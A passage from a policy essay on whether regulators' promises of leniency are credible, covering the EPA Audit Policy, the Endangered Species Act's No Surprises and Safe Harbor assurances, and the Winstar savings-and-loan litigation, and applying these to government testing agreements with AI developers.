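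The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that immunity would remove the incentive to avoid negligent management. Opponents quoted by Westword feared that companies with a history of lawbreaking would report years of violations in one audit to avoid the fines. The EPA objected that a firm could profit from a serious violation, disclose it later and keep the profit.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

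The EPA responded to the state laws with a policy of its own, *Incentives for Self-Policing*, usually called the Audit Policy. It published the final version in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. Under the policy, the agency divides a penalty into two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, meaning what the firm gained by not complying. The other, the gravity-based part, is the punishment. The EPA waives the whole of the punishment if a firm meets nine conditions:

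1. The firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking compliance.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law required.
3. It disclosed the violation promptly. By 2007 the policy allowed 21 days from discovery.
4. It came forward before the EPA or another regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
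6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a similar violation recently.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm and presented no imminent and substantial danger.
9. The firm cooperated with the agency.

A firm that meets every condition except the first can have up to 75 per cent of the punishment waived. In either case, the EPA can still collect the economic benefit unless the amount is insignificant. It generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that qualifies, but individuals remain liable for their own crimes.

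Under these terms, Coors would have saved the $100,000 penalty in its settlement if it had met all nine conditions, but it could still have owed the $137,000. In October 1997, the telephone company GTE settled more than 600 violations at 314 facilities under the policy. It paid $52,000 for its economic benefit, and the EPA waived $2.38 million in penalties.

The fourth condition directs the discount towards violations that officials would probably have missed, which firms have the least reason to report. The eighth condition keeps the agency from promising leniency in the cases where it would be most tempted to break its word. Few officials could spare a firm after a fatal explosion, so firms would have had little reason to believe a promise to do so. The condition makes the rest of the promise easier to believe, but it gives firms no assurance about the worst violations they discover.

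The policy does not bind the EPA as a regulation would, and the agency stated that the policy created no rights for anyone else. Nor does it bind the Justice Department, which brings the criminal cases, or private citizens, who can sue polluters under many environmental laws. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas complained that the agency could change the policy without notice. The EPA preferred to keep its discretion, and it argued that secrecy would damage public trust and that nobody had shown a privilege to be necessary.

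### When another government can still punish

Most major American environmental laws are federal, but the EPA lets states run many of the programmes. If the agency thinks a state has treated a violator too gently, it can bring its own case over the same violation, which is known as over-filing. A state could therefore promise immunity only from its own enforcement. If a Colorado firm disclosed a violation to the state, federal officials could use that disclosure against it.

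Some organizations sought immunity under the 1994 law. The best account is in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Environmental Audits* (1998), the record of an October 1997 hearing. In 1995 the Denver Water Board, which supplies the city's water, hired consultants to audit its operations. The consultants found minor hazardous-waste violations and discharges into old storm sewers that had been going on since before 1972. The board told the state health department, corrected most of the problems within a week and asked for immunity. The EPA then asked the board for hundreds of pages of documents about the violations and said openly that it was considering its own case.

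Patricia Bangert, of the Colorado attorney general's office, testified that 25 organisations had disclosed violations under the state's law and that the EPA had threatened to over-file against three that had used the law's immunity provisions. Those three make up 12 per cent of the organisations, close to the one-in-ten chance of a sanction assumed in the earlier worked example, although the 12 per cent counts threats rather than penalties. In Texas, five companies that had disclosed violations under the state's audit law received letters of inquiry from the EPA in December 1996 and January 1997, and were still under investigation at the time of the hearing.

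Both accounts came from state officials who wanted Congress to protect their laws. At the same hearing, Steven Herman, the EPA's head of enforcement, defended the agency's approach. He said federal law required states running these programmes to keep enough power to obtain information and impose penalties, and that audit laws went too far when they took those powers away. This is a serious argument, because a state could otherwise attract industry by forgiving pollution that drifts into its neighbours. But it did not help a firm that had disclosed a violation in reliance on a state statute.

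The EPA also pressured the states. It could withdraw a state's authority to run a federal programme, and it delayed or limited approvals for states whose audit laws it disliked. Texas removed immunity and privilege for criminal violations in 1997, and Utah changed its law too. Environmental groups asked the agency to take programmes away from Colorado, Idaho, Michigan, Ohio and Texas, according to Waste360's *Self-Audits Inspire Leniency From States*, and some states adopted an administrative policy instead of a statute partly to avoid such challenges. A firm in an affected state therefore had two reasons to doubt the state's promise, since the EPA might ignore it and the state might withdraw it.

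The Independence Institute blamed the lack of federal protection for the small number of firms using the state laws. That is plausible, but the figures do not show how many would have come forward with that protection. Colorado's 25 disclosers in about three years seem a fair number compared with the 225 companies that had used the EPA's policy nationwide by October 1997. In states with such laws, 47 per cent of facilities that did not audit told the National Conference of State Legislatures that they were still concerned about agencies using audit reports against them. Only 22 per cent of facilities in those states did not audit, so this is about a tenth of all the facilities surveyed there.

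Stoner and Miller replied that the EPA had rarely used audits in enforcement, so the fear was "based more on perception than reality". Even if they were right that such use was rare, a firm decides whether to audit based on the risk it perceives. The EPA had also contributed to the fear by sending inquiries to firms that had just disclosed.

### What made firms come forward

The EPA's experience with steel mills suggests that firms responded to the threat of inspection when they also had a way to avoid the penalty. In 1996 the agency's Midwestern office wrote to 22 mini-mills (small steelworks with electric furnaces). It offered them reduced penalties under the Audit Policy if they audited themselves and corrected what they found, and told them inspections would begin in 1997. Twelve disclosed violations, and none had to pay a penalty for them.

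Stoner and Miller describe a similar offer to rock-crushing companies in Missouri, most of which had not done the emission tests that the law required. Any company that came forward within three months and did the tests would pay a reduced penalty set in advance. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid about $20,000 each on average. The EPA then pursued the companies that had not reported, and the last of these cases settled for about $400,000. If that sum was typical, which we can't tell from one settlement, reporting was cheaper for any company that put its chance of being caught above 5 per cent.

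Neither programme had a control group, so some of these firms might have reported their violations without the letters. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) tested the question more systematically with data on disclosures under the Audit Policy. It found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for a programme like the one for mini-mills. They were also more likely to do so if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

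Stretesky and Gabriel found similar evidence in a 2005 study. They compared companies that disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, with companies whose violations regulators had discovered. Those that disclosed were more likely to be in industries and regions with frequent inspections.

The worked model predicts the finding on inspections, but the finding on immunity appears to conflict with the state legislatures' survey, in which facilities were equally likely to have disclosed regardless of their state's law. Short and Toffel's evidence deserves more weight here because they used records of actual disclosures and could account for how closely regulators had been watching each facility. Still, inspections and immunity laws were not randomly assigned, and firms in states that passed immunity laws may already have been more willing to cooperate.

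The results support the view that firms disclose when staying silent seems risky and disclosing seems safe. They also help explain why the Coors fine need not have reduced disclosure everywhere. Other firms could have concluded that regulators punish those who confess, or that regulators had begun to take unreported emissions seriously. But recent enforcement in these studies generally meant pressure on a facility that might be hiding something, and nobody has shown that penalizing a firm for its own disclosure encourages disclosure in the same way.

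### How regulators treated the firms afterwards

A firm that discloses also has to consider whether it will attract more inspectors. The EPA made no promise about this and insisted that auditing did not replace inspections. Some of its staff were suspicious of firms that came forward. A former EPA lawyer told the researchers Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", and an inspector told them that a facility with one mistake was probably making others.

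*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found a gentler response from regulators, who on average inspected facilities less after the facilities had disclosed a violation. The study combined disclosures under the Audit Policy with federal records of Clean Air Act inspections from 1991 to 2003, for about 560,000 yearly observations of individual facilities. The facilities that disclosed violations also had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from leaking or ruptured tanks. Toffel and Short measured these releases because regular audits should catch poor maintenance before it causes an accident.

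The evidence for both effects, fewer abnormal releases and fewer inspections, was clear at facilities that already had clean compliance records but absent at those with worse records. A firm with a bad reputation therefore could not count on improving it by reporting its own violations. Regulators seem to have been right to distinguish between the two groups, since only the firms with good records became measurably safer.

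An earlier study by Stafford of two years of enforcement also found that the EPA reduced its scrutiny of facilities that disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) report that disclosing firms went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and conclude that the lighter enforcement was justified.

Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company that has just hired a capable environmental manager might report old violations and also have fewer new accidents, but the manager would have prevented those accidents even without the report. Regulators who only want to know which firms need watching can still use disclosure as a sign of good management. For firms, the inspection results matter more than the reasons behind them. Disclosure did not generally lead to the closer scrutiny that the ratchet effect would predict, and firms with clean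 records received a benefit that the EPA had never promised.

### Whether firms reported only minor violations

By 2003 many more firms had used the Audit Policy. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), an early draft of Toffel and Short's study, counts nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Critics doubted the value of these disclosures. Pfaff and Sanchirico argued in 2004 that firms did not report significant violations under the policy because it was a "bad deal" for them.

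The policy's design makes this likely. The discount excludes violations that caused serious harm, and a firm that discloses a large violation may still have to hand over the resulting profit and pay for an expensive repair. Many of the disclosures concerned paperwork, such as unlabelled hazardous materials or missing reports on toxic emissions. Others were more serious, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required pollution controls.

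A violation's legal category is also an unreliable guide to its importance. A missing emissions report may be a harmless clerical error, or it may hide a large source of pollution that nobody has measured. In the order against Coors, 156 of the 189 violations concerned notifications and permits, but the case involved hundreds of tons of emissions a year that the official estimates had missed.

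## The No Surprises promise to American landowners

The EPA's Audit Policy offered leniency for firms' past violations. Landowners with rare animals on their property worry instead that officials who learn more about a species will later restrict more of the land. The government needs these landowners' help because more than half of the protected species in the United States have 80 per cent of their habitat outside federal land. In 1994 it promised owners who agreed to a conservation plan that it would not demand more from them later.

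### Why owners keep protected species away

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes killing, trapping or harming it. In 1975 the Interior Department defined harm to include damage to habitat that kills or injures wildlife, for instance by stopping it from breeding or feeding. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995. The restriction applies only where the species is present, so an owner of identical land without the species can lawfully clear it, and has a reason to do so before the animals arrive. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders called this early clearing the "scorched earth" technique.

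Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether forest owners in North Carolina behaved this way. They studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, which usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, which could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

Let g be the chance that woodpeckers settle on a plot, d the chance that officials then find them, L the owner's loss if they do, and C the cost of cutting the trees before their best age. In Lueck and Michael's model the owner cuts early when

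gdL > C.

If g is one in five, d is one in two and L is $200,000, the owner expects to lose $20,000 by waiting and will cut early if doing so costs less. Closer inspection made firms in the disclosure model more willing to report, but here a higher d gives owners more reason to destroy the habitat, because they can lawfully remove what inspectors would have found.

The study used government surveys of 1,199 private plots that could have become woodpecker habitat. Owners cut 385 of them between the 1984 and 1990 surveys. Lueck and Michael counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and controlled for the age, type and value of the trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of harvest was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 per cent with 171, the average in the area with the most woodpeckers.

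Owners in that area also cut their trees about 3.3 years earlier than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly early. The average would also fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. Ben Cone, an owner known for his disputes with the US Fish and Wildlife Service, had shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills region removed enough forest to support 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Only 84 colonies had lived on private land there in the early 1980s. But the Act also stopped some owners from cutting occupied forest, and they could not tell which effect was larger.

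The evidence has other weaknesses. The estimates using colonies within 5 miles were not statistically significant, perhaps because some of those owners were already barred from cutting. The woodpeckers also cluster in the Sandhills, so some unmeasured feature of the region may explain part of the difference. An earlier paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), found that industrial owners responded to the risk but other private owners did not.

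Still, *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found similar evidence in a different setting, estimating that landowners developed their land about a year sooner after officials published a map of protected habitat. Early cutting also seems to have faded when the rules softened. Lueck and Michael (2004) found it in North Carolina data from the 1980s but saw little sign of it in the 1990s. By then the Fish and Wildlife Service had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and had begun to offer owners protection from future restrictions. The data cannot separate the effect of the smaller burden from that of the greater certainty.

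### Habitat conservation plans and the 1994 promise

In 1982 Congress created a permit for owners whose lawful activities would harm some protected animals. To get one, an owner must write a habitat conservation plan that limits and offsets the harm as far as practicable and has adequate funding. The activity must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery. Congress modeled the permit on a plan for San Bruno Mountain in California, which protected two rare butterflies while development went ahead.

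A 1982 congressional report said that officials should demand more from permit holders only as the plan allowed. Few landowners sought permits on that basis. In August 1994 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, which enforce the Endangered Species Act, made the assurance explicit in a policy called No Surprises. They made the policy a binding regulation with the *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998), which treats later changes as follows.

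| What changes | What officials may require of an owner who follows the plan |
|---|---|
| Something the plan provides for, such as a fire in an area prone to fires | The measures written in the plan |
| Something foreseeable that the plan leaves out | Nothing more without the owner's consent |
| Something nobody could reasonably have foreseen | Adjustments to the existing conservation work or on land already set aside, but no additional land, water or money |

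Officials have to prove that a change was unforeseeable. The agencies gave the eruption of Mount St Helens as an example. If a plan combined predator control with captive breeding and one worked much better than the other, officials could ask for more of it, as long as the owner's total costs did not rise. The promise lasts as long as the permit and covers only species named in it.

The agencies had also proposed a "permit shield", under which complying with the permit would count as complying with the Act even if policies or circumstances changed. They dropped it from the final rule because they doubted it would survive in court. A court had upheld a similar shield for hazardous-waste permits, but those permits last at most ten years and the EPA can modify them when it learns something new. The agencies kept a policy of not prosecuting owners who obey their permits, which gives owners less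 protection than a regulation would.

### Safe Harbor agreements

A conservation plan suits an owner who wants to build or cut timber where protected animals already live, but it does little for an owner who might attract more of them by letting trees grow old. The Fish and Wildlife Service introduced Safe Harbor agreements for the second kind of owner in 1995 and wrote the policy into its regulations in 1999.

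Under the woodpecker agreement that News From The States describes, surveyors count the birds on the property when the owner joins, and the owner must maintain at least that number. If more arrive, the owner may later remove their nesting trees without penalty, after giving officials 60 days' written notice so that they can try to move the birds. The loss L in the model falls almost to zero for new arrivals, so the owner no longer has a reason to cut early. The public may lose the extra birds when the owner removes the trees, but it might never have had them without the agreement.

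### How much of the growth the promise explains

The agencies had approved 14 conservation plans by 1992. By June 2000 there were more than 260 permits covering over 20 million acres, with more than 200 further plans in preparation, according to their *Notice of Availability of a Final Addendum to the Handbook* (2000). Approvals had risen from one or two plans a year to about 30. The agencies' revised *Habitat Conservation Planning Handbook* counts more than 1,000 plans approved since 1996, on over 46 million acres.

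The agencies credited No Surprises with much of the early growth. Their argument has some merit. The ban on harming habitat dated from 1975 and the permits from 1982, but together they had led to only 14 plans in a decade, so something that changed after 1992 brought owners in.

However, the agencies also sped up approvals, created an easier route for projects with minor effects and published a handbook. The Supreme Court's 1995 decision ended owners' hope that judges would strike down the habitat restriction, making it riskier to go without a permit. The official totals do not show how many plans owners began just before and just after August 1994, so nobody can use them to isolate the effect of the promise.

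In June 2004 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved permits for a plan covering a million acres and 146 species in western Riverside County, California. CP&DR, a California planning newsletter, reported that the plan lacked the No Surprises guarantee, although officials could add it later. The county was growing fast and may have needed the permits badly enough to accept weaker terms. The guarantee probably explains a substantial part of the growth in such plans, but no one has shown how much.

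### The objection that officials knew too little

In many of the more than 800 comments on the proposed rule, commenters argued that it gave landowners certainty but gave the species none. They wrote that fire, disease, drought and climate change might be unforeseen in a particular plan but are not uncommon. Many permits last for years and cover large areas and many species, so something unexpected is likely to happen to some of them.

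A later study of conservation plans, supported by the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, gave critics more evidence. Several people cited it when they told the agencies that officials were issuing permits despite serious biological uncertainty. Some wanted a moratorium because they thought too little was known about the species to fix conservation measures for so long.

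The agencies replied that the study had confirmed existing plans used the best information available. That only partly answers the criticism, because the best available information about a rare species may still be poor. They argued more convincingly that waiting also did harm, because owners were destroying thousands of acres of habitat a year without any plan. Where important facts were missing, they said, they would either refuse the permit or require "adaptive management", in which the plan sets out in advance how the conservation work will change if monitoring shows that it is failing. An owner who has agreed to such a clause must make those changes despite the No Surprises promise.

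The government took responsibility for whatever the plans failed to foresee, but set no money aside for it. Commenters asked for a guaranteed source of funds, and the agencies answered that only Congress could create one. They added that they could exchange federal land for habitat without a new appropriation, and that enforcing the Act also depended on yearly budgets. But when the government enforces the Act against an owner, it can make the owner pay for protection. No Surprises rules that out for the costs it covers, so the species may be harmed if Congress provides no money.

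Decades later, it is still hard to tell how the species fared. Harl, Madden and colleagues reviewed 629 plans covering 748 species and found so many required documents missing that they could not measure the programme's overall impact or judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

### The lawsuits over the rule

Environmental groups sued in 1996, arguing in *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Babbitt* that the agencies had adopted the 1994 No Surprises policy without proper procedure. The agencies settled by agreeing to take public comments, which led to the 1998 rule.

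The next dispute involved a separate rule that lets officials revoke a permit even if the owner has complied, when continuing the activity would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery and nobody has remedied the problem in time. Federal judge Emmet Sullivan struck down the revocation rule because the Fish and Wildlife Service had not given the public a proper chance to comment, according to the Federal Register. He had not decided whether No Surprises itself violated the Act. In 2004 the service's director told staff to stop approving permits altogether.

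The service readopted the revocation rule in December 2004, and it still lists both rules among its regulations on conservation plans. By then, owners had gone through about eight years of litigation over a promise meant to give them certainty. People can still disagree about what a settled rule means. Looking back on ten years of the Riverside plan, Ouellette and Landry report that it had conserved nearly 400,000 acres, but that uncertainty about how the service applied No Surprises had become an obstacle.

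### The 2026 change to the meaning of harm

In April 2025 the agencies proposed to delete the definition of harm that had brought habitat under the Act. They published the final rule in July 2026, effective 14 September. The Department of the Interior (2026) based the change on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* (2026), activities that affect habitat without directly affecting the animals may no longer need a permit.

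The new rule leaves No Surprises in place but gives landowners less reason to seek its protection. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, had warned that the proposal would remove a key incentive for writing plans. Börk, an expert interviewed by News From The States, made the same point about Safe Harbor, saying that owners who can already cut the trees do not need an agreement that lets them do so.

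The National Law Review notes that existing permits do not have to be reassessed. An owner who set land aside under a plan may therefore remain bound by it, while a neighbour who never cooperated may be free to clear similar land. The government has kept its promise not to demand more, but that promise did not guarantee that the original agreement would stay worthwhile for the owner. Owners could conclude that they should wait next time. It is too early to know whether applications for new plans have fallen.

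Owners cannot safely ignore the old restriction yet. Private citizens can sue over a take regardless of the agencies' policy, and a court might still interpret the statute as covering habitat. Conservation groups have also sued to block the change (Wear 2026, *The Definition of Harm*), and the courts had not decided the main challenges by the end of October (Jones 2026, *ESA Take Rule Narrows Wildlife Protection*). An owner who gave up a permit now would immediately lose its assurances and could need them again if the groups won.

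### Promising stability when knowledge is poor

No Surprises limits what an owner pays, but officials can still learn more and act on it at public expense. This makes the promise easier to keep than one never to change the rules. Officials can also reduce its cost by writing more possible changes into the plan at the start. They can include only changes they can imagine, however, so the promise is most expensive when they know little about what might change.

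The length of the promise also matters, because a mistake in a plan that lasts for decades can do far more damage than one in a hazardous-waste permit that expires within ten years. A government that knows little about what it is regulating could offer firm terms for a short period and renegotiate them when they expire. Short terms would suit AI better than forestry, because developers replace their models within months, while a woodpecker may need a 70-year-old pine.

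## The savings-and-loan promises that Congress broke

The No Surprises rule is still in force, but Congress withdrew a promise that federal regulators had made to American savings institutions in the 1980s. Some of them sued for breach of contract and won. Their cases show how credible a contract can make a regulator's promise, and how long a firm may wait to be paid.

### An insurer without enough money

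Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as mortgages, often at interest rates fixed for decades. When market rates rose in the late 1970s, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured the deposits, could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. By 1985 it had $4.55 billion in reserves, while its parent agency, the Bank Board, estimated that the closures would cost $15.8 billion, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

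The Bank Board therefore asked healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. More than 300 such mergers took place between 1980 and 1986, compared with 48 liquidations. Failing thrifts owed more than they owned, so buyers needed an incentive. Regulators had little cash, so they offered favourable accounting instead.

When a company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, accountants record the excess as an asset called goodwill, which normally represents things like reputation and loyal customers. In these rescues, the excess was the gap between what the failed thrift owed and what it owned. Regulators let the buyer record that gap as "supervisory goodwill" and count it as capital, the margin of assets over debts that every thrift had to maintain.

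### The promise on a balance sheet

The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a healthy thrift that takes over a failing one.

| | Buyer | Failing thrift | Merged, goodwill counts | Merged, goodwill excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Supervisory goodwill | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Deposits and other debts | 940 | 500 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
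| Capital | 60 | −100 | 60 | −40 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 6% | −25% | 4% | −2.9% |

If goodwill counts as capital, the merged thrift just meets the 4 per cent minimum that applied in 1981. If regulators stop counting it, the thrift immediately becomes insolvent under their rules, although its loans and deposits have not changed. To reach even a 3 per cent minimum, it would have to raise about $85 million, more than the buyer's entire capital before the merger.

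The accounting also made buyers look more profitable. The failed thrift's loans rose in value as repayment approached, and buyers could record that gain over about seven years while writing off the goodwill over as long as 40. If those loans account for the whole $100 million gap in the example, the merged thrift records a gain of about $14 million and a write-off of $2.5 million each year. After seven years, only the write-offs continue.

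Glendale Federal, a California thrift, took a much larger risk in 1981 when, with $277 million in capital, it took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million. Its accountants estimated that liquidating the Florida thrift would have cost FSLIC about $800 million after selling the assets. Whether the mergers saved the government money overall is less certain. FSLIC's director said in 1982 that mergers had historically cost about 70 per cent as much as liquidation, but government auditors later warned that the agency's analyses might understate the cost of mergers.

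### The 1989 statute

By 1988 FSLIC was insolvent by more than $50 billion. In August 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which abolished FSLIC and required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3 per cent of their assets. Thrifts could no longer count goodwill toward this requirement, except that they could use some supervisory goodwill to meet up to half of it during a transition that ended by 1995. In the example, that allowance would be worth about $21 million, and the merged thrift would still have negative capital. More than 500 thrifts reported that they failed at least one of the new capital requirements.

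Congress knew it was undoing the regulators' agreements. Representative Gary Ackerman complained that the bill was "changing the rules in the middle of the game". Supporters answered that the government had to be able to abandon requirements that had proved disastrous, and they defeated two amendments that would have given the affected thrifts some protection.

Congress broke its promise after the buyers had absorbed the failed thrifts and could not hand them back, which made this a case of time inconsistency. But Congress had a respectable reason. Goodwill could not repay depositors, and counting it as capital had let weak thrifts grow without a real cushion against losses. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, list reduced capital requirements among the causes of a crisis that cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

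The government also needed willing buyers less than before. Congress eventually gave $91 billion to a new agency for dealing with failed thrifts, so officials no longer had to use accounting promises to arrange rescues. In the earlier model of the government's choice, V (the yearly value of the other side's cooperation) had fallen.

### Why the government lost in court

Three buyers took their claims to the Supreme Court. Regulators had seized the thrifts of two of them, Winstar and Statesman, while Glendale had survived by raising private capital. In July 1996 the Court ruled for all three, seven to two, though the seven disagreed about the reasons. Justice David Souter wrote the main opinion, most of which had the support of four justices.

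The government argued that its documents only described the accounting policy of the time. Glendale's main agreement did not mention goodwill, but it incorporated the Bank Board's resolutions and letters from the same date, which set out how goodwill would be treated. Souter thought a buyer would have been mad to stake its existence on a policy that regulators could drop the next day, especially as they had often changed the capital rules.

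The government's next defence was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts do not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless it says so unmistakably. Souter answered that these contracts left Congress free to change the law and only made the government pay for the consequences. He compared them to Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a promise that it will rain tomorrow, where the person promising cannot control the weather but takes on the risk that it stays dry.

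Souter accepted that the doctrine would apply if paying damages amounted to exempting the firm from the law, as refunding a tax would for a company that had been promised an exemption. But Glendale would still have to hold real capital after being compensated, so damages would not cancel the capital rule. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three justices, found this distinction unconvincing and applied the doctrine. He still thought the promise was unmistakable, because a promise to regulate in a certain way only for as long as the government chose would not be a promise.

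Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that lawyers could avoid the doctrine by asking for damages instead of an exemption. His criticism is fair, because a large enough damages award could discourage Congress from changing a law almost as effectively as an injunction.

The government also argued that its agencies could not bargain away Congress's powers and had no express authority to do so. Souter again answered that Congress had kept its powers, and he cited a 1978 statute that let FSLIC guarantee a buyer against loss from taking over a failing thrift.

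The last defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects the government from liability when a "public and general" act happens to prevent it from performing a contract. In the leading case, from 1925, the government had sold silk to a man named Horowitz, and a federal embargo on rail shipments delayed delivery. The silk's price had fallen by the time it arrived, but the government owed him nothing. Souter concluded that the doctrine did not cover FIRREA because a substantial part of the law's effect was to release the government from its own contracts. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion.

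A fourth justice, Sandra Day O'Connor, joined them in a further argument. Even where the doctrine applies, it only puts the government in the position of a private party whose performance has become impossible. That party is not excused if the contract assigned it the risk, or if both sides expected the event. Here both sides had reason to expect a change, because the capital rules had changed three times in 1982 alone. The government had stressed this history to argue that Glendale could not have relied on the rules staying the same, but the history also explained why Glendale needed a contract to protect it if they changed.

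### Whether broken contracts drive partners away

Souter warned that a government that could easily escape its contracts would lose credibility "at the bargaining table" and pay more for what it needed. Justice Stephen Breyer added that some firms might refuse to deal with it at all. Rehnquist replied that the government had always contracted under the old doctrines and, as far as he knew, "with no diminution in bidders."

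Neither side offered measurements, and the aftermath of FIRREA does not settle the matter. The government had replaced its promises with cash, so buyers who accepted it after 1989 did not have to trust regulators as much.

Damages can still make a promise more credible by making it costlier to break. In the earlier model, officials keep their word when G, their gain from breaking it, is less than the value of the cooperation they would lose. If they would also owe damages of M, the condition becomes

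G < δ/(1 − δ) × V + M.

In that example, officials with an even chance of leaving office each year stood to gain $60 million and lose about $16 million by breaking the promise. Immediate damages of more than $44 million would persuade them to keep it. Damages due in ten years would deter them far less, because $100 million due then is worth $35 million today at a δ of 0.9, but only about $34,000 at these officials' δ of 0.45.

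The officials would also have to care about how much the government pays for a broken promise. In the thrift cases, a fund that had inherited FSLIC's debts paid the judgments and settlements with money from an open-ended appropriation, according to the *Executive Management Report* for 2002 from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which managed the fund. An agency that can break a promise without reducing its own budget has less reason to keep it.

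### How much the thrifts recovered

The Supreme Court decided only that the government was liable. Each thrift then had to prove its loss, which courts could measure in several ways. Expectation damages cover the profits a thrift would have made if the government had kept its promise. Reliance damages cover what the thrift lost by acting on the promise, and restitution returns the benefit the thrift gave the government.

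Lost profits are hard to prove because a court has to estimate what a thrift would have earned over several years with capital it did not have. By February 1998 Glendale's damages trial had lasted a year, according to the Federalist Society's *Recent Developments in Goodwill Litigation* (1998). The trial court awarded Glendale $909 million. In 2001 an appeals court threw out the award because it found the claims for lost profits and restitution too speculative, and told the trial court to calculate Glendale's reliance losses instead. *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* (Murphy, 2001) reports that the same appeals court also ruled that year that another thrift, California Federal, could try to prove lost profits.

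The government fought most of the other cases too. In December 1997 a trial judge called some of its arguments weak and suggested settlement talks, but the government kept arguing that many of the deals differed from the three before the Supreme Court. By July 2000, thrift buyers had filed 141 suits. Curry and Shibut count $40 million in paid judgments, $135 million in settlements and $983 million in unpaid judgments. Nearly all of the unpaid amount was an award to Glendale that was later cancelled. A year later, Murphy found that only 15 of about 120 cases had ended, nine of them in dismissal.

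Murphy put the remaining claims at $20 billion to $30 billion. Some thrift lawyers thought the cases could cost taxpayers as much as $50 billion, according to FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (2001). The FDIC recorded $718 million in goodwill settlements and litigation expenses for 2005, up from $32 million in 2004.

Anchor Savings waited longer than most for damages. According to the law firm Jones Day (2009), the 1989 statute forced Anchor to sell its East Coast branches and a profitable mortgage business, and to shrink its assets by $2 billion. Anchor won $356 million, which could not restore the business it had sold, and the trial court did not decide on damages until March 2008, almost 19 years after the statute.

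### What an AI testing agreement would need

The thrifts had given regulators expensive help by taking on other firms' debts. They had not admitted any wrongdoing, and their lawsuits did not show whether firms tell regulators less after a broken promise. But a developer could use the same kind of contract to protect itself when it lets government testers examine a model.

The agreement would have to promise the developer specific treatment in return for access, such as a period to repair a fault before officials restrict the model. If it only arranged the testing, a court would have no such promise to enforce. The officials who sign it would also need legal authority to promise compensation. A statute allowed FSLIC to guarantee buyers against loss, but an agency's general power to make voluntary testing agreements might not cover such guarantees.

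The contract would also have to make the government bear the cost of a change in policy. Statesman had agreed in its contract to obey all applicable laws, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the government from paying when the law changed. Souter contrasted this with a case in which another thrift's contract had expressly let the government change the capital rules without owing anything.

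Some contract terms might not have to be explicit. In a later savings-and-loan case, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals of these claims, held that Congress had breached an implied duty of good faith by withdrawing benefits the buyers had been promised. The court limited damages to what the original contract allowed. A developer would still need a binding contract to rely on this duty. It would have a better case against a restriction aimed at its model than against a general rule for all frontier models.

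The parties would be wise to agree on damages in advance, perhaps as a sum for each day a model is offline. Anthropic had sold Fable 5 for only three days when it shut the model down in June 2026, so a court would have had little sales history for estimating lost profits. Reliance damages might cover little more than the cost of taking part in the tests. An agreed sum would avoid some of this uncertainty, but it would not keep the model available to customers.

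The public documents from the 2026 episode offer no such protection. The June executive order creates no enforceable rights, and Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions leaves Anthropic with the risk of a policy change. The voluntary framework was still secret in mid-October, and public descriptions of CAISI's signed agreements do not make clear whether any of them promises compensation.

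## Bank examiners who rate the same bank differently

Two sets of officials take turns examining many American banks under identical rules, and one set is stricter. This inconsistency is smaller than the one large rule change that hurt the thrifts in the Winstar litigation, but banks face it every year or so. Economists have studied tens of thousands of these examinations, so they can estimate the difference in strictness and how banks respond to it.

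### How the rotation works

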